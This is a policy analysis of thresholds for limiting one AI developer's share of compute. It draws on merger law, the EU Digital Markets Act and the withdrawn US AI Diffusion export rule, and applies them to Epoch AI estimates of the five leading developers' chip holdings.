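The Digital Markets Act, which the EU adopted in 2022, regulates "gatekeepers", large platforms that businesses depend on to reach customers. Its thresholds are absolute sizes, but it combines them with a presumption similar to the one in merger law. The Commission presumes that a company is a gatekeeper if it passes all of these tests:

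- Its annual EU turnover was at least €7.5 billion in each of the last three years, or its average market value was at least €75 billion in the last year.
- It offers the same platform service in at least three EU countries.
- In each of the last three years, the service had at least 45 million monthly users and 10,000 yearly business users in the EU.

The user figure is about a tenth of the EU's population. The money figures came from negotiation. The Commission proposed €6.5 billion and €65 billion, and the European Parliament wanted €8 billion and €80 billion.

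A company that passes the tests must tell the Commission within two months. Once designated, it has six months to comply with duties such as letting users move their data and not ranking its own services above rivals'. It must also inform the Commission of every planned acquisition in the digital sector, however small. Fines can reach 10% of worldwide turnover.

Companies have rebutted the presumption for some services but not others. In 2023 the Commission designated six companies but accepted that Gmail and Outlook.com were not gateways despite their size, and it later agreed with Apple that iMessage was not one either. ByteDance argued that most of its market value came from China, but it lost in court. The Commission can also designate a service below the thresholds after an investigation, as it did with the iPad's operating system in 2024.

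The Commission is using the same power to examine cloud computing. In November 2025 it opened investigations into whether Amazon's and Microsoft's cloud services should count as gatekeepers even though they did not meet the thresholds, and it aimed to decide within about a year. A third investigation concerns whether the law's duties suit cloud services. Counting monthly users makes sense for a social network, but it can miss the importance of a cloud company that is indispensable to a few hundred large customers. A compute regulator would face the same difficulty with any test designed for consumer products.

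### The AI Diffusion Framework

The nearest precedent for a compute threshold is the Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion, a US export-control rule that companies never had to follow. The Biden administration issued it in January 2025 to control where advanced AI chips went. It divided the world into three groups: the United States and 18 close allies, countries such as China that could get almost no chips, and everyone else.

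Large cloud companies based in the United States or an allied country could apply for a status that let them build data centres abroad without a licence for each shipment. In return they had to limit where they placed their AI compute:

- No more than 25% of the company's total could be outside the United States and the allies.
- No more than 7% could be in any single country outside that group.
- A company based in the United States had to keep at least half of its total there.

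A company using its full 25% would therefore have had to spread it over at least four countries. The White House's *Ensuring U.S. Security and Economic Strength in the Age of Artificial Intelligence* (2025) gives the purpose as "keeping frontier training at home" while letting trusted companies expand.

Other buyers faced fixed limits. A company based outside the allied group could qualify to buy the equivalent of up to 320,000 advanced chips over two years. Companies without special status shared a limit of about 50,000 chips per country.

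This was a legal limit on a share of AI compute, which no current AI law has. Officials had to define a unit that worked across different chips, and they chose one based on rated speed, much like the H100e. They also had to decide what to count in a company's total.

But the 7% cap was a share of each company's own compute. It limited how much of that compute could be in one country, so a company that owned every AI chip in the world could have complied. The cap may even have helped the largest companies, because the limit rose with a company's total. A company with 5 million H100e, roughly what Google owned at the end of 2025, could have placed 350,000 in a single country, which is more than the whole two-year allowance of a qualifying foreign company. A cloud company with 100,000 H100e could have placed 7,000.

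The rule took effect on publication, but the Bureau of Industry and Security, the Commerce Department's export-control agency, gave companies 120 days to comply with most of it. On 13 May 2025, two days before that period ended, the Trump administration announced it was withdrawing the rule. It said the rule would burden American companies and damage relations with the countries outside the allied group. AGORA's *AI Diffusion Rule (US BIS)*, an entry in a database of AI laws, lists it as defunct. So nobody knows whether companies could have measured their compute consistently enough for a 7% cap, or how they would have tried to get around it.

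### What transfers to compute

Merger law's method for measuring market shares transfers fairly well to AI compute. The Department of Justice's 2010 guidelines let the agencies use capacity instead of revenue when a product is much the same whoever sells it. The guidelines exclude capacity that a firm has committed elsewhere and would not redirect if prices rose. Regulators could use the same test to decide whether to count the chips that Meta uses to rank posts. If Meta could move them to its AI laboratory quickly and would gain by doing so, they belong in the total.

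Defining the market is harder. Merger agencies ask whether a single owner of all the products in a proposed market could profitably raise prices, usually by 5%. This test could identify a market for renting AI chips, but it would not show which developers to count when the worry is political power, because that harm does not depend on what customers pay.

The biggest difference is how shares change. Merger rules and bank caps apply to a transaction, which has a date and two parties that a regulator can order to stop. Compute shares mostly change when developers build or rent data centres. Anthropic's rental of Colossus 1 moved about 280,000 H100e without any company changing hands. A law could treat very large rental contracts as acquisitions, but construction has no second party and may take years.

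Nocke and Whinston measure the effects of mergers, so their result doesn't carry over to internal growth either. If the most efficient firm in Cournot's model cuts its costs and expands, the HHI and total output can both rise while the price falls. A 100-point rise in the HHI can therefore have opposite effects on customers depending on whether it comes from a merger or from construction. How a developer grew matters much less for political power. A developer with half of all frontier compute could be equally dangerous whether it bought its rivals or outbuilt them, so a rule aimed at that danger should not copy the bank caps' exemption for internal growth.

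A rebuttable presumption suits compute because estimates of developers' chips have wide margins of error, and the developers know the true figures and can use them to correct a wrong estimate. Graded consequences also suit uncertain data. In the Basel system, an error near a threshold changes a bank's extra capital requirement by half a percentage point or one point, while an error near a strict cap could wrongly block a deal.

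According to the 2010 guidelines, even a highly concentrated market can be very competitive if shares change a lot over short periods as firms compete. Anthropic's compute grew almost sixfold in 2025, so one year's shares are weak evidence of lasting dominance. Delay is less of a problem for bank regulators, who used figures from the end of 2024 for the November 2025 list, with the resulting charges applying from January 2027. A compute regulator with the same two-year delay would be acting on a ranking from before OpenAI overtook Google DeepMind.

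## Setting a trigger for compute and choosing what it sets off

A regulator looking at the compute figures for the end of 2025 could have found a serious problem or none at all, depending on the rule. The table applies six possible rules to Epoch AI's median estimates, using a cumulative world total of 16 million H100e. Epoch AI doesn't propose any of these rules, and the results are simple arithmetic on its figures.

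| Rule | Result at the medians | Over the line? |
|---|---|---|
| HHI above 1,800 among the five developers | 2,219 | Yes |
| One developer above 30% of the five's compute | OpenAI, 28.4% | No |
| One developer above 10% of the world's running compute | OpenAI, 10.9% | Yes |
| Leader above 35% and more than twice the size of the next | 28.4%, 1.1 times | No |
| One developer's share of the five up more than 5 points in a year | Anthropic, up 5.2 | Yes |
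| HHI up more than 100 in a year | Up 24 | No |

### How firm the results are

The first rule is useless for this group, because any five developers have an HHI of at least 2,000.

The data aren't good enough to say whether any of the five developers was above the 30% threshold. Google DeepMind has 36% of their combined compute if its true figure is at the top of its interval, and OpenAI has 31% if Google DeepMind's figure is at the bottom. OpenAI also passes 30%, with no change in its own compute, if Anthropic or Meta Superintelligence Labs is at the bottom of its interval. If the five errors are independent, OpenAI has about a one-in-three chance of being above 30% and Google DeepMind has nearly a one-in-four chance, so the odds are roughly even that at least one developer was above it.

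Whether a company exceeds the 10% threshold can depend on how world compute is counted. OpenAI has 10.9% if the installation lag is one quarter and 14.5% if it is two, but 8.7% if all chips sold are counted. A law that said only "the world's AI compute" would therefore leave room for a long court dispute. Google DeepMind is just under the threshold, at 9.9%, with a one-quarter lag.

The fourth rule copies the dominant-firm test in the 1982 merger guidelines. It is the most robust of the six rules, because its result would change only if at least two estimates were badly wrong in opposite directions.

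A rule on yearly change needs shares for both years:

| Developer | End of 2024 | End of 2025 | Change (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 26.3% | 28.4% | +2.1 |
| Google DeepMind | 28.6% | 25.8% | −2.8 |
| Anthropic | 14.3% | 19.4% | +5.2 |
| Meta Superintelligence Labs | 16.9% | 16.3% | −0.7 |
| SpaceXAI | 13.8% | 10.0% | −3.8 |

Anthropic's rise is only just over the 5-point line, and its interval for 2025 allows for a rise of anywhere from 0.3 to 11.5 points. The rule also singles out a challenger that was catching up with the leaders, which is an odd target for a law against concentration. Applying the rule only to developers that already have more than a quarter of the total would fix this. OpenAI would then be the only developer covered whose share rose, and its rise of 2.1 points is well short of the line.

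The yearly change in the HHI can miss large shifts in shares, because they can cancel out. Changes in the HHI work better for assessing single transactions. On the end-2025 figures, Anthropic's rental of Colossus 1 would have added 128 points, more than the 100-point threshold used in merger law.

### How much warning a threshold gives

If a group's compute grows faster than the world total by a constant factor, its share reaches a level *T* after this many years:

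$$t = \frac{\ln(T/s_0)}{\ln g}$$

Here *s*₀ is the group's share now, and *g* is its yearly growth factor divided by the world's. In May 2026, Epoch AI gave what it called a "naïve illustration", in which the top two developers have 20% of world compute and quadruple their compute every year while the world total triples. In that case *g* is 4/3, and the pair's share would pass 30% after about 1.4 years, in autumn 2027, and 50% after about 3.2 years, in summer 2029.

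These dates are very sensitive to the difference in growth rates:

| The pair grows faster than the world by | Years from 20% to 30% | Years from 20% to 50% |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 4.3 | 9.6 |
| 33% | 1.4 | 3.2 |
| 50% | 1.0 | 2.3 |

The formula can't hold for long, because at the middle rate it gives the pair a share above 100% after 5.6 years. Epoch AI expects that once the leaders have taken most of the available supply, their growth will become tied to growth in total chip production.

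Part of the warning time is gone before a regulator can use it. Epoch AI published its estimates for the end of 2025 about nine months later. If an investigation takes another year, the total delay is 1.75 years. To act before a share reaches some level *D*, the regulator has to set the line at:

$$L = \frac{D}{g^{d}}$$

where *d* is the delay in years. With *g* at 4/3, a regulator who wants to act before the pair reaches 50% needs a line at about 30%. If the pair grows 50% faster than the world, the line has to be about 25%. Faster reporting would allow a higher line, and so fewer false alarms.

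Dylan Patel, who founded the research firm SemiAnalysis, expects a faster shift. In Dwarkesh Podcast's *Anthropic & OpenAI will have most of the world's compute by 2028* (August 2026), he estimated that Anthropic and OpenAI were taking about 30% of the compute the world was adding in 2026 and would take 40% to 50% in 2027. If the trend continued, he said, they would control most of the world's usable compute towards the end of 2028. In Epoch AI's illustration, they have about 42% by then.

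Patel's yearly figures allow a rough check. He expects the world to add about 30 gigawatts in 2026, 50 in 2027 and 70 in 2028, bringing the total to about 200. Suppose OpenAI and Anthropic start with 3.3 gigawatts, take 30% of the first year's additions and 45% of the second's, and each year's new chips do 1.5 times as much work per watt as the last. The 1.5 is an assumption. The two companies would then need about 65% of the compute added in 2028 to end that year with half the world's total. Their share of the total can't rise above half until their share of new additions does.

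Patel himself said it would be "a little difficult" for the two companies to take 70% to 80% of new compute, as a still more aggressive scenario would require. They would have to outbid everyone else, perhaps paying $25 million to $50 million per megawatt instead of the usual $10 million to $15 million. He also thinks regulation could slow them down by keeping their best models off the market. Like Epoch AI, he counts the Amazon chips that run Anthropic's models for Amazon's customers as Anthropic's compute.

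Steady growth now looks less certain than it did in August. MacCarthy and Klaus (2026), in *The Coming Data Center Slowdown Might be Good for AI Developers*, describe a November fall in AI stocks that wiped out about $3 trillion, and expect data centres to grow more slowly. They cite the research firm Gartner's estimate that the industry will spend $7 trillion on infrastructure through 2030 and earn only $3.6 trillion in related revenue.

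A slowdown gives regulators more time only if it narrows the gap between the leaders' growth and everyone else's. If all growth rates fell by the same proportion, *g* would not change. A crash could eliminate the warning period, because a leader can buy a failing rival in a day. Wheeler (2026) warns in *How an AI bust can make Big AI bigger* that dominant firms could absorb rivals this way unless regulators act first. If OpenAI had bought SpaceXAI at the end of 2025, its share of the five companies' compute would have risen from 28% to 38%.

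Contracts can show concentration earlier than counts of running chips do. Patel says companies usually sign up for compute well before anyone builds it, and he bases his figure for 2027 partly on deals they have already signed. A regulator that collected these contracts could see a company's share rising a year or more ahead, though some of the planned data centres would open late or never.

### Arguments for setting the number in advance

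A regulator can act faster with a fixed threshold than by judging each developer case by case, because it doesn't have to prove harm before it starts. That matters when a developer's share could go from 30% to 50% in under two years.

A fixed threshold is also harder to manipulate. *How to pace the US frontier*, by a group of AI forecasters called AI Futures Project, compares fixed percentages of compute with having outside assessors estimate each company's risk. Companies would press the assessors to call their AI safe, and a hostile government could use subjective assessments to punish a company it disliked. A percentage applies to every company equally, and corruption is easier to catch when the rule is clear. *Keep the Future Human*, an essay by the physicist Anthony Aguirre, similarly argues for limits that are "as unambiguous as possible", though his limits are absolute amounts of compute.

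Even with a fixed rule, companies will lobby over the threshold and the definitions before the law passes, as they did over the EU's Digital Markets Act. But that argument happens once, in public, and before anyone knows exactly which companies will exceed the threshold in five years.

A trigger based on share is harder for a developer to predict than one based on an absolute amount, because its share depends on everyone else's chips as well as its own. ITIF (2025), a technology think tank in Washington, raised this objection to the AI Diffusion Framework's caps on countries, arguing that an exporter could hardly know whether a sale would take a country over its cap unless a government body added up all sales, including those of foreign firms. A share-based law would need the same central count. The regulator could publish the total once a year and use it for the following twelve months,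 so that each developer knew in advance how many H100e would put it over the threshold.

### Arguments against a fixed threshold

The most obvious objection is that the number is arbitrary. Researchers who want international limits on AI disagree about where to set them. *How to Catch a GPU* (2026) compares eight proposals, and the four that set numbers would ban training runs above thresholds from 10^24 to 10^27 FLOP, a thousandfold range.

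Danger probably rises gradually with compute, so any single threshold will be somewhat arbitrary, as a speed limit is. This does little damage if crossing the threshold has mild consequences that a company can contest, but much more if it automatically stops the company from building. Under a rebuttable presumption, for example, OpenAI could show that its true share was 26%, or that it couldn't use its compute in the way the regulator feared.

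Uncertain data are a bigger problem, since regulators can't currently tell reliably whether a developer exceeds a 30% limit. They can use the whole range of estimates instead of the median. OpenAI's share runs from 22% to 33% across its own interval. A law could require an inquiry when the top of the range is above 30%, and impose a burdensome restriction only when the bottom is also above 30%. OpenAI would then face an inquiry but no restriction, which seems right given how little anyone outside the company knows about its compute.

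The set of developers also changes. Two new developers the size of SpaceXAI would cut OpenAI's share of the group from 28% to 24%, even if OpenAI had as much compute as before. A law that named five companies would soon be out of date, and one that let officials choose the list would invite lobbying over every addition. The law could instead count every developer above a set size and require a yearly review. The review should cover the method as well as the number, because a better estimate of installation times could suddenly change OpenAI's estimated share of world compute by several percentage points.

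The hardest objection is that compute share is only weakly linked to harm. Patel estimates that the leading Chinese laboratories, apart from ByteDance's, have at most 100 to 200 megawatts each, about a tenth of what OpenAI had at the end of 2025, yet their public models are not far behind in quality. He also estimates that the main training run for Anthropic's Mythos model used under 200 megawatts for roughly two months. A developer far below any plausible share threshold could therefore train a dangerous model.

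A regulator could reduce false alarms by requiring a second condition besides a high share, such as a large lead over the next developer or evidence that customers can't switch. But the regulator would also miss more real dangers, because every condition has to hold before the rule applies. Share-based rules should therefore supplement the existing rules for individual models.

On balance, a fixed share is a good reason to start asking questions but not to impose a cap automatically, because the share is measured too roughly and its link to harm is too weak.

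### Why the cost of the response should set the line

A simple comparison shows how high a threshold should be. Suppose a developer's position is dangerous with probability *p* and the danger would cause harm *H*. A response costs *C*, whether or not the danger is real, and prevents a fraction *e* of the harm. It is worthwhile if:

$$p > \frac{C}{eH}$$

The table uses invented numbers, with *H* set at 1,000. It converts each probability into a developer's share of frontier compute on the assumption that *p* is the square of that share, so a developer with half of the total has a 25% probability of being dangerous.

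| Response | Cost | Harm prevented | Probability needed | Share needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Disclosure | 1 | 5% | 2% | 14% |
| Investigation | 5 | 10% | 5% | 22% |
| Safety duties | 30 | 25% | 12% | 35% |
| Access obligations | 60 | 25% | 24% | 49% |
| Limits on growth | 200 | 50% | 40% | 63% |

Disclosure prevents little harm by itself, but it costs so little that a low threshold makes sense. A limit on growth prevents ten times as much harm but costs 200 times as much, so it needs much stronger evidence. With these numbers, every developer except SpaceXAI would have to disclose its compute, and the regulator would investigate OpenAI and Google DeepMind, but no other measure would take effect yet.

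The result depends heavily on *H*. If the harm were ten times as large, limits on growth would make sense at a share of 20% and would already apply to OpenAI and Google DeepMind. People may disagree about the right threshold because they disagree about how bad the worst outcome could be.

If Anyone Builds It's *But you're advocating control of how many advanced AI computer chips individuals can own* is an extreme example of this reasoning. The page, from the website of a book arguing that superintelligent AI would kill everyone, suggests that nobody should own more than about eight unmonitored H100 chips. It argues that setting the limit too high would mean "everyone dies", while setting it too low would prevent a few people from pursuing interesting projects.

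Under the formula, a harm that large justifies almost any response that has some chance of working. Whether a response is justified then depends on *e*, the fraction of the harm it prevents. If limiting the leader lets a more reckless rival catch up, *e* could be negative, and no value of *H* would justify the limit.

### Matching the response to the evidence

Disclosure has to come first, and it should be triggered by an absolute amount of compute, because a regulator can't calculate any developer's share until it has figures from all the large developers, including those whose shares turn out to be small. The reports could also show how each developer divides its chips between research and serving customers.

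Suppliers can check these reports. One idea in *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (2024), by Sastry, Heim and colleagues, is an international registry of AI chips. As the University of Cambridge describes it, makers, sellers and resellers would report every transfer to the registry, which would be audited regularly and would show how much compute each company and country had. The registry is the closest match to what a concentration index needs, although it would list the chips' owners, not their users.

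When a developer's range of possible shares reaches the threshold, the natural next step is an investigation. At first, the regulator would mainly try to replace the estimate with an actual count. If OpenAI's actual share proved to be 24%, the regulator could close the case; at 33%, it could go on to examine how the company uses its chips and who inside it can direct them.

Safety duties should depend mostly on what a model can do, because a dangerous model is just as dangerous when its developer has a small share of frontier AI compute. A high share could justify extra duties aimed at preventing the misuse of power inside the company, such as outside audits of who can instruct its largest internal AI systems.

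AI Futures Project proposes a more demanding duty for all frontier companies, whatever their share. Each would have to use at least 70% of its compute to serve outside customers and at least 25% for safety research, leaving at most 5% for making its models more capable. To avoid arguments over what counts as safety research, a company would have to publish the results and most of the code. Using that compute to improve its own products would then help its competitors just as much.

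For OpenAI at the end of 2025, the remaining 5% would have been about 87,000 H100e, less than its fleet two years earlier. AI Futures Project would start with a trial in which companies set aside 5% to 20% for safety. It is most confident about the full restrictions once AI can do all of a company's software engineering.

Access obligations respond to a different problem, a company that others can't avoid dealing with. *The Inference Bottleneck* (2026) proposes that such a company offer outside customers the same quality of service as its own products get, disclose how it routes their requests and license access on fair terms. These duties would apply only when observable evidence showed that the company was acting as a gatekeeper, since the aim "is not to punish scale". Its share of compute can't provide that evidence, because a developer with 40% of all compute could use it mainly for research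 and have few customers that depend on its services, while a smaller developer could be essential to thousands of businesses.

Limits on growth need the most evidence. A regulator could reasonably require that the whole range of estimates has been above the threshold for two years running, that the leader is well ahead of the next developer, and that milder measures have failed. Even then, the regulator would do better to start by limiting acquisitions and very large rental contracts rather than construction, because blocking a contract leaves the chips available to someone else, while blocking a data centre may mean that nobody gets them.

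Governments have already considered rising duties of this kind for exports. In March 2026, Tom's Hardware reported on a draft US rule with three levels, based on Nvidia's GB300 chips:

- Shipments of up to 1,000 chips, or about 2,500 H100e, would go through a simplified review.
- Larger installations would need approval in advance and might have to accept inspections.
- For one company running about 200,000 chips in a country, or roughly 500,000 H100e, that country's government would have to negotiate with Washington, with investment in US infrastructure as part of the deal.

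The draft uses absolute sizes, but a share-based law could use the same structure.

### How developers could avoid a trigger

Renting chips is the easiest way around a rule that counts compute by owner, since OpenAI and Anthropic own almost none. Counting by user fixes this, but a developer could still lower its total by having another company serve its models. Epoch AI's total for OpenAI, for example, excludes the Microsoft chips that run OpenAI's models for Microsoft's customers. OpenAI used about half of its compute for inference in 2025. If it had moved half of that work to Microsoft's own service, its share of the five companies' combined compute would have fallen from 28% to 23%, even though the same chips would have been running the same models. A law would therefore have to count all compute that serves a developer's models, whoever pays for it, or at least require that figure to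 be published separately.

Cloud companies could report which customers are using their chips. *Governing Through the Cloud* (2024) describes them as useful intermediaries between regulators and developers, but notes that many have close ties to the developers they would be checking. Google owns Google DeepMind, and Amazon and Microsoft have invested in developers that are their customers. The paper recommends extra steps to keep cloud companies independent, and suggests that competition law could limit the partnerships that give them the strongest reasons to collude. An auditor could also check a cloud company's report against chip makers' sales and the electricity its data centres use.

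A company could evade a rule that counts affiliates separately by splitting itself up. If OpenAI had divided itself into two equal companies with the same owners, the five developers' HHI would have fallen from 2,219 to 1,814, and Google DeepMind would have become the leader. The usual remedy is to add affiliates' compute together, as California does with revenue. But a developer could also evade the rule by paying an outside company to generate training data on that company's chips. For this reason, AI Futures Project would ban frontier companies from buying AI-generated data.

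Developers can get around rules that apply to single clusters by dividing work among data centres. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (2025) predicts that limits on how many chips can work together will become less effective as developers get better at training models across separate sites. Regulators may struggle to spot this evasion unless they can add up compute use over time and across sites. A threshold based on a developer's share of total compute is harder to evade this way, because it counts the developer's chips wherever they are. However, developers would be tempted to start large contracts just after the annual count, so the regulator should use an average over the year.

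Moving offshore is the hardest to stop. A US regulator could require American companies to report their foreign data centres, but it would have little power over a foreign developer that rents from a foreign cloud company. *The Closing Window* (2026) describes an international system that would cover such cases by tracking chip production and allowing new chips to go only to monitored data centres. The system is meant to let governments restrict training if they come to see it as too dangerous, but its records would also show each developer's share of compute. No such agreement exists, so a national trigger has to rely on chip makers' sales records and accept a larger margin of error in estimates of compute abroad.

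### Caps slow careful and careless developers alike

A cap on share applies equally to developers that test their models thoroughly and developers that don't. Suppose a law had limited each of the five developers to 25% of their combined compute at the end of 2025. OpenAI would have given up about 211,000 H100e and Google DeepMind about 51,000, and the other three would have received them. The two leaders would then have been exactly level. In the racing model described earlier, that is the most dangerous position if teams know each other's capabilities.

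A 25% cap would also do little to slow the technology. It would leave OpenAI with about 1.5 million H100e. *Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models* (2025) examines which past improvements in AI methods researchers could have found under limits on hardware or total operations. It concludes that caps alone are unlikely to slow such progress dramatically. Even limits 10 to 100 times below what frontier training used in 2025 might only slow it somewhat.

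One way to protect careful developers is to let them grow if they show their precautions are good enough. This requires the subjective judgements that a fixed number avoids. AI Futures Project thinks a well-run system would still be better than fixed percentages of compute, because most of the extra time from fixed percentages comes early, when AI is less capable and slowing down matters less. It also warns that a badly run version could crowd out simpler rules that are harder to game.

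Foreign competitors pose the same difficulty on a larger scale. Patel argues that restrictions already slow American developers more than the Chinese companies that release open models. AI Futures Project estimates that the United States leads by about four to eight months. But it estimates that China would need about a year to catch up if American development stopped, because Chinese developers learn so much from American models. That would give the United States room for a temporary limit, but very little for a permanent one that no other country adopted.

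### Who has proposed a limit on share

Very few people have proposed limiting one developer's share of all AI compute. In the nearest suggestion, *LLM Harms* (2025) mentions antitrust scholars who favour compute quotas modelled on telecoms regulators' caps on radio spectrum. This second-hand mention is weak evidence that anyone has worked out such a plan in detail.

Most proposals set absolute limits. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) would ban training runs above 10^24 FLOP and monitor clusters equivalent to 16 or more H100 chips. Every number listed in *How to Catch a GPU* is also an amount of compute or a processing speed. These proposals are mainly meant to stop anyone from building an uncontrollable AI, so how evenly developers share the chips matters little to that goal.

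Some plans use percentages of a company's own compute. The AI Futures Project's minimums work this way, as did the AI Diffusion Framework's limits on how much of its compute a cloud company could place abroad. Neither plan would stop one company from having most of the world's compute. Brookings also objected that the AI Diffusion Framework would sharply reduce the market for American chips.

*AI Cap-and-Trade* (2026) proposes limiting the computation companies use and letting them trade allowances, mainly to reward efficiency. Trading could increase concentration, because the companies that earn the most from compute could outbid the others. Patel says Anthropic has earned as much as $50 million per megawatt from compute that costs $10 million to $15 million, so it could outbid most other companies for allowances. The scheme would therefore need a separate limit on how many allowances one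 company can hold.

Another approach is to help competitors instead of restraining the leader. *Promoting AI Innovation Through Competition*, from Georgetown University's research centre CSET, warns that large technology companies can use their control of computing infrastructure to hold back rivals. It proposes increasing competition among suppliers and widening access to compute, but does not propose capping anyone's share.

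Radio spectrum is the best precedent for a cap on one firm's share of a scarce input. According to PYMNTS, William Baer, then head of the US Justice Department's antitrust division, backed limits on how much spectrum one wireless company could hold, which could have kept AT&T and Verizon from bidding on some frequencies in a planned auction. But the government hands out spectrum, and the supply is nearly fixed, so whatever one carrier can't buy is left for the others. Private companies make AI chips, and they decide how many to make partly based on orders from their largest customers. Capping those customers' purchases could leave more chips for their rivals at first, but later lead manufacturers to build fewer factories.
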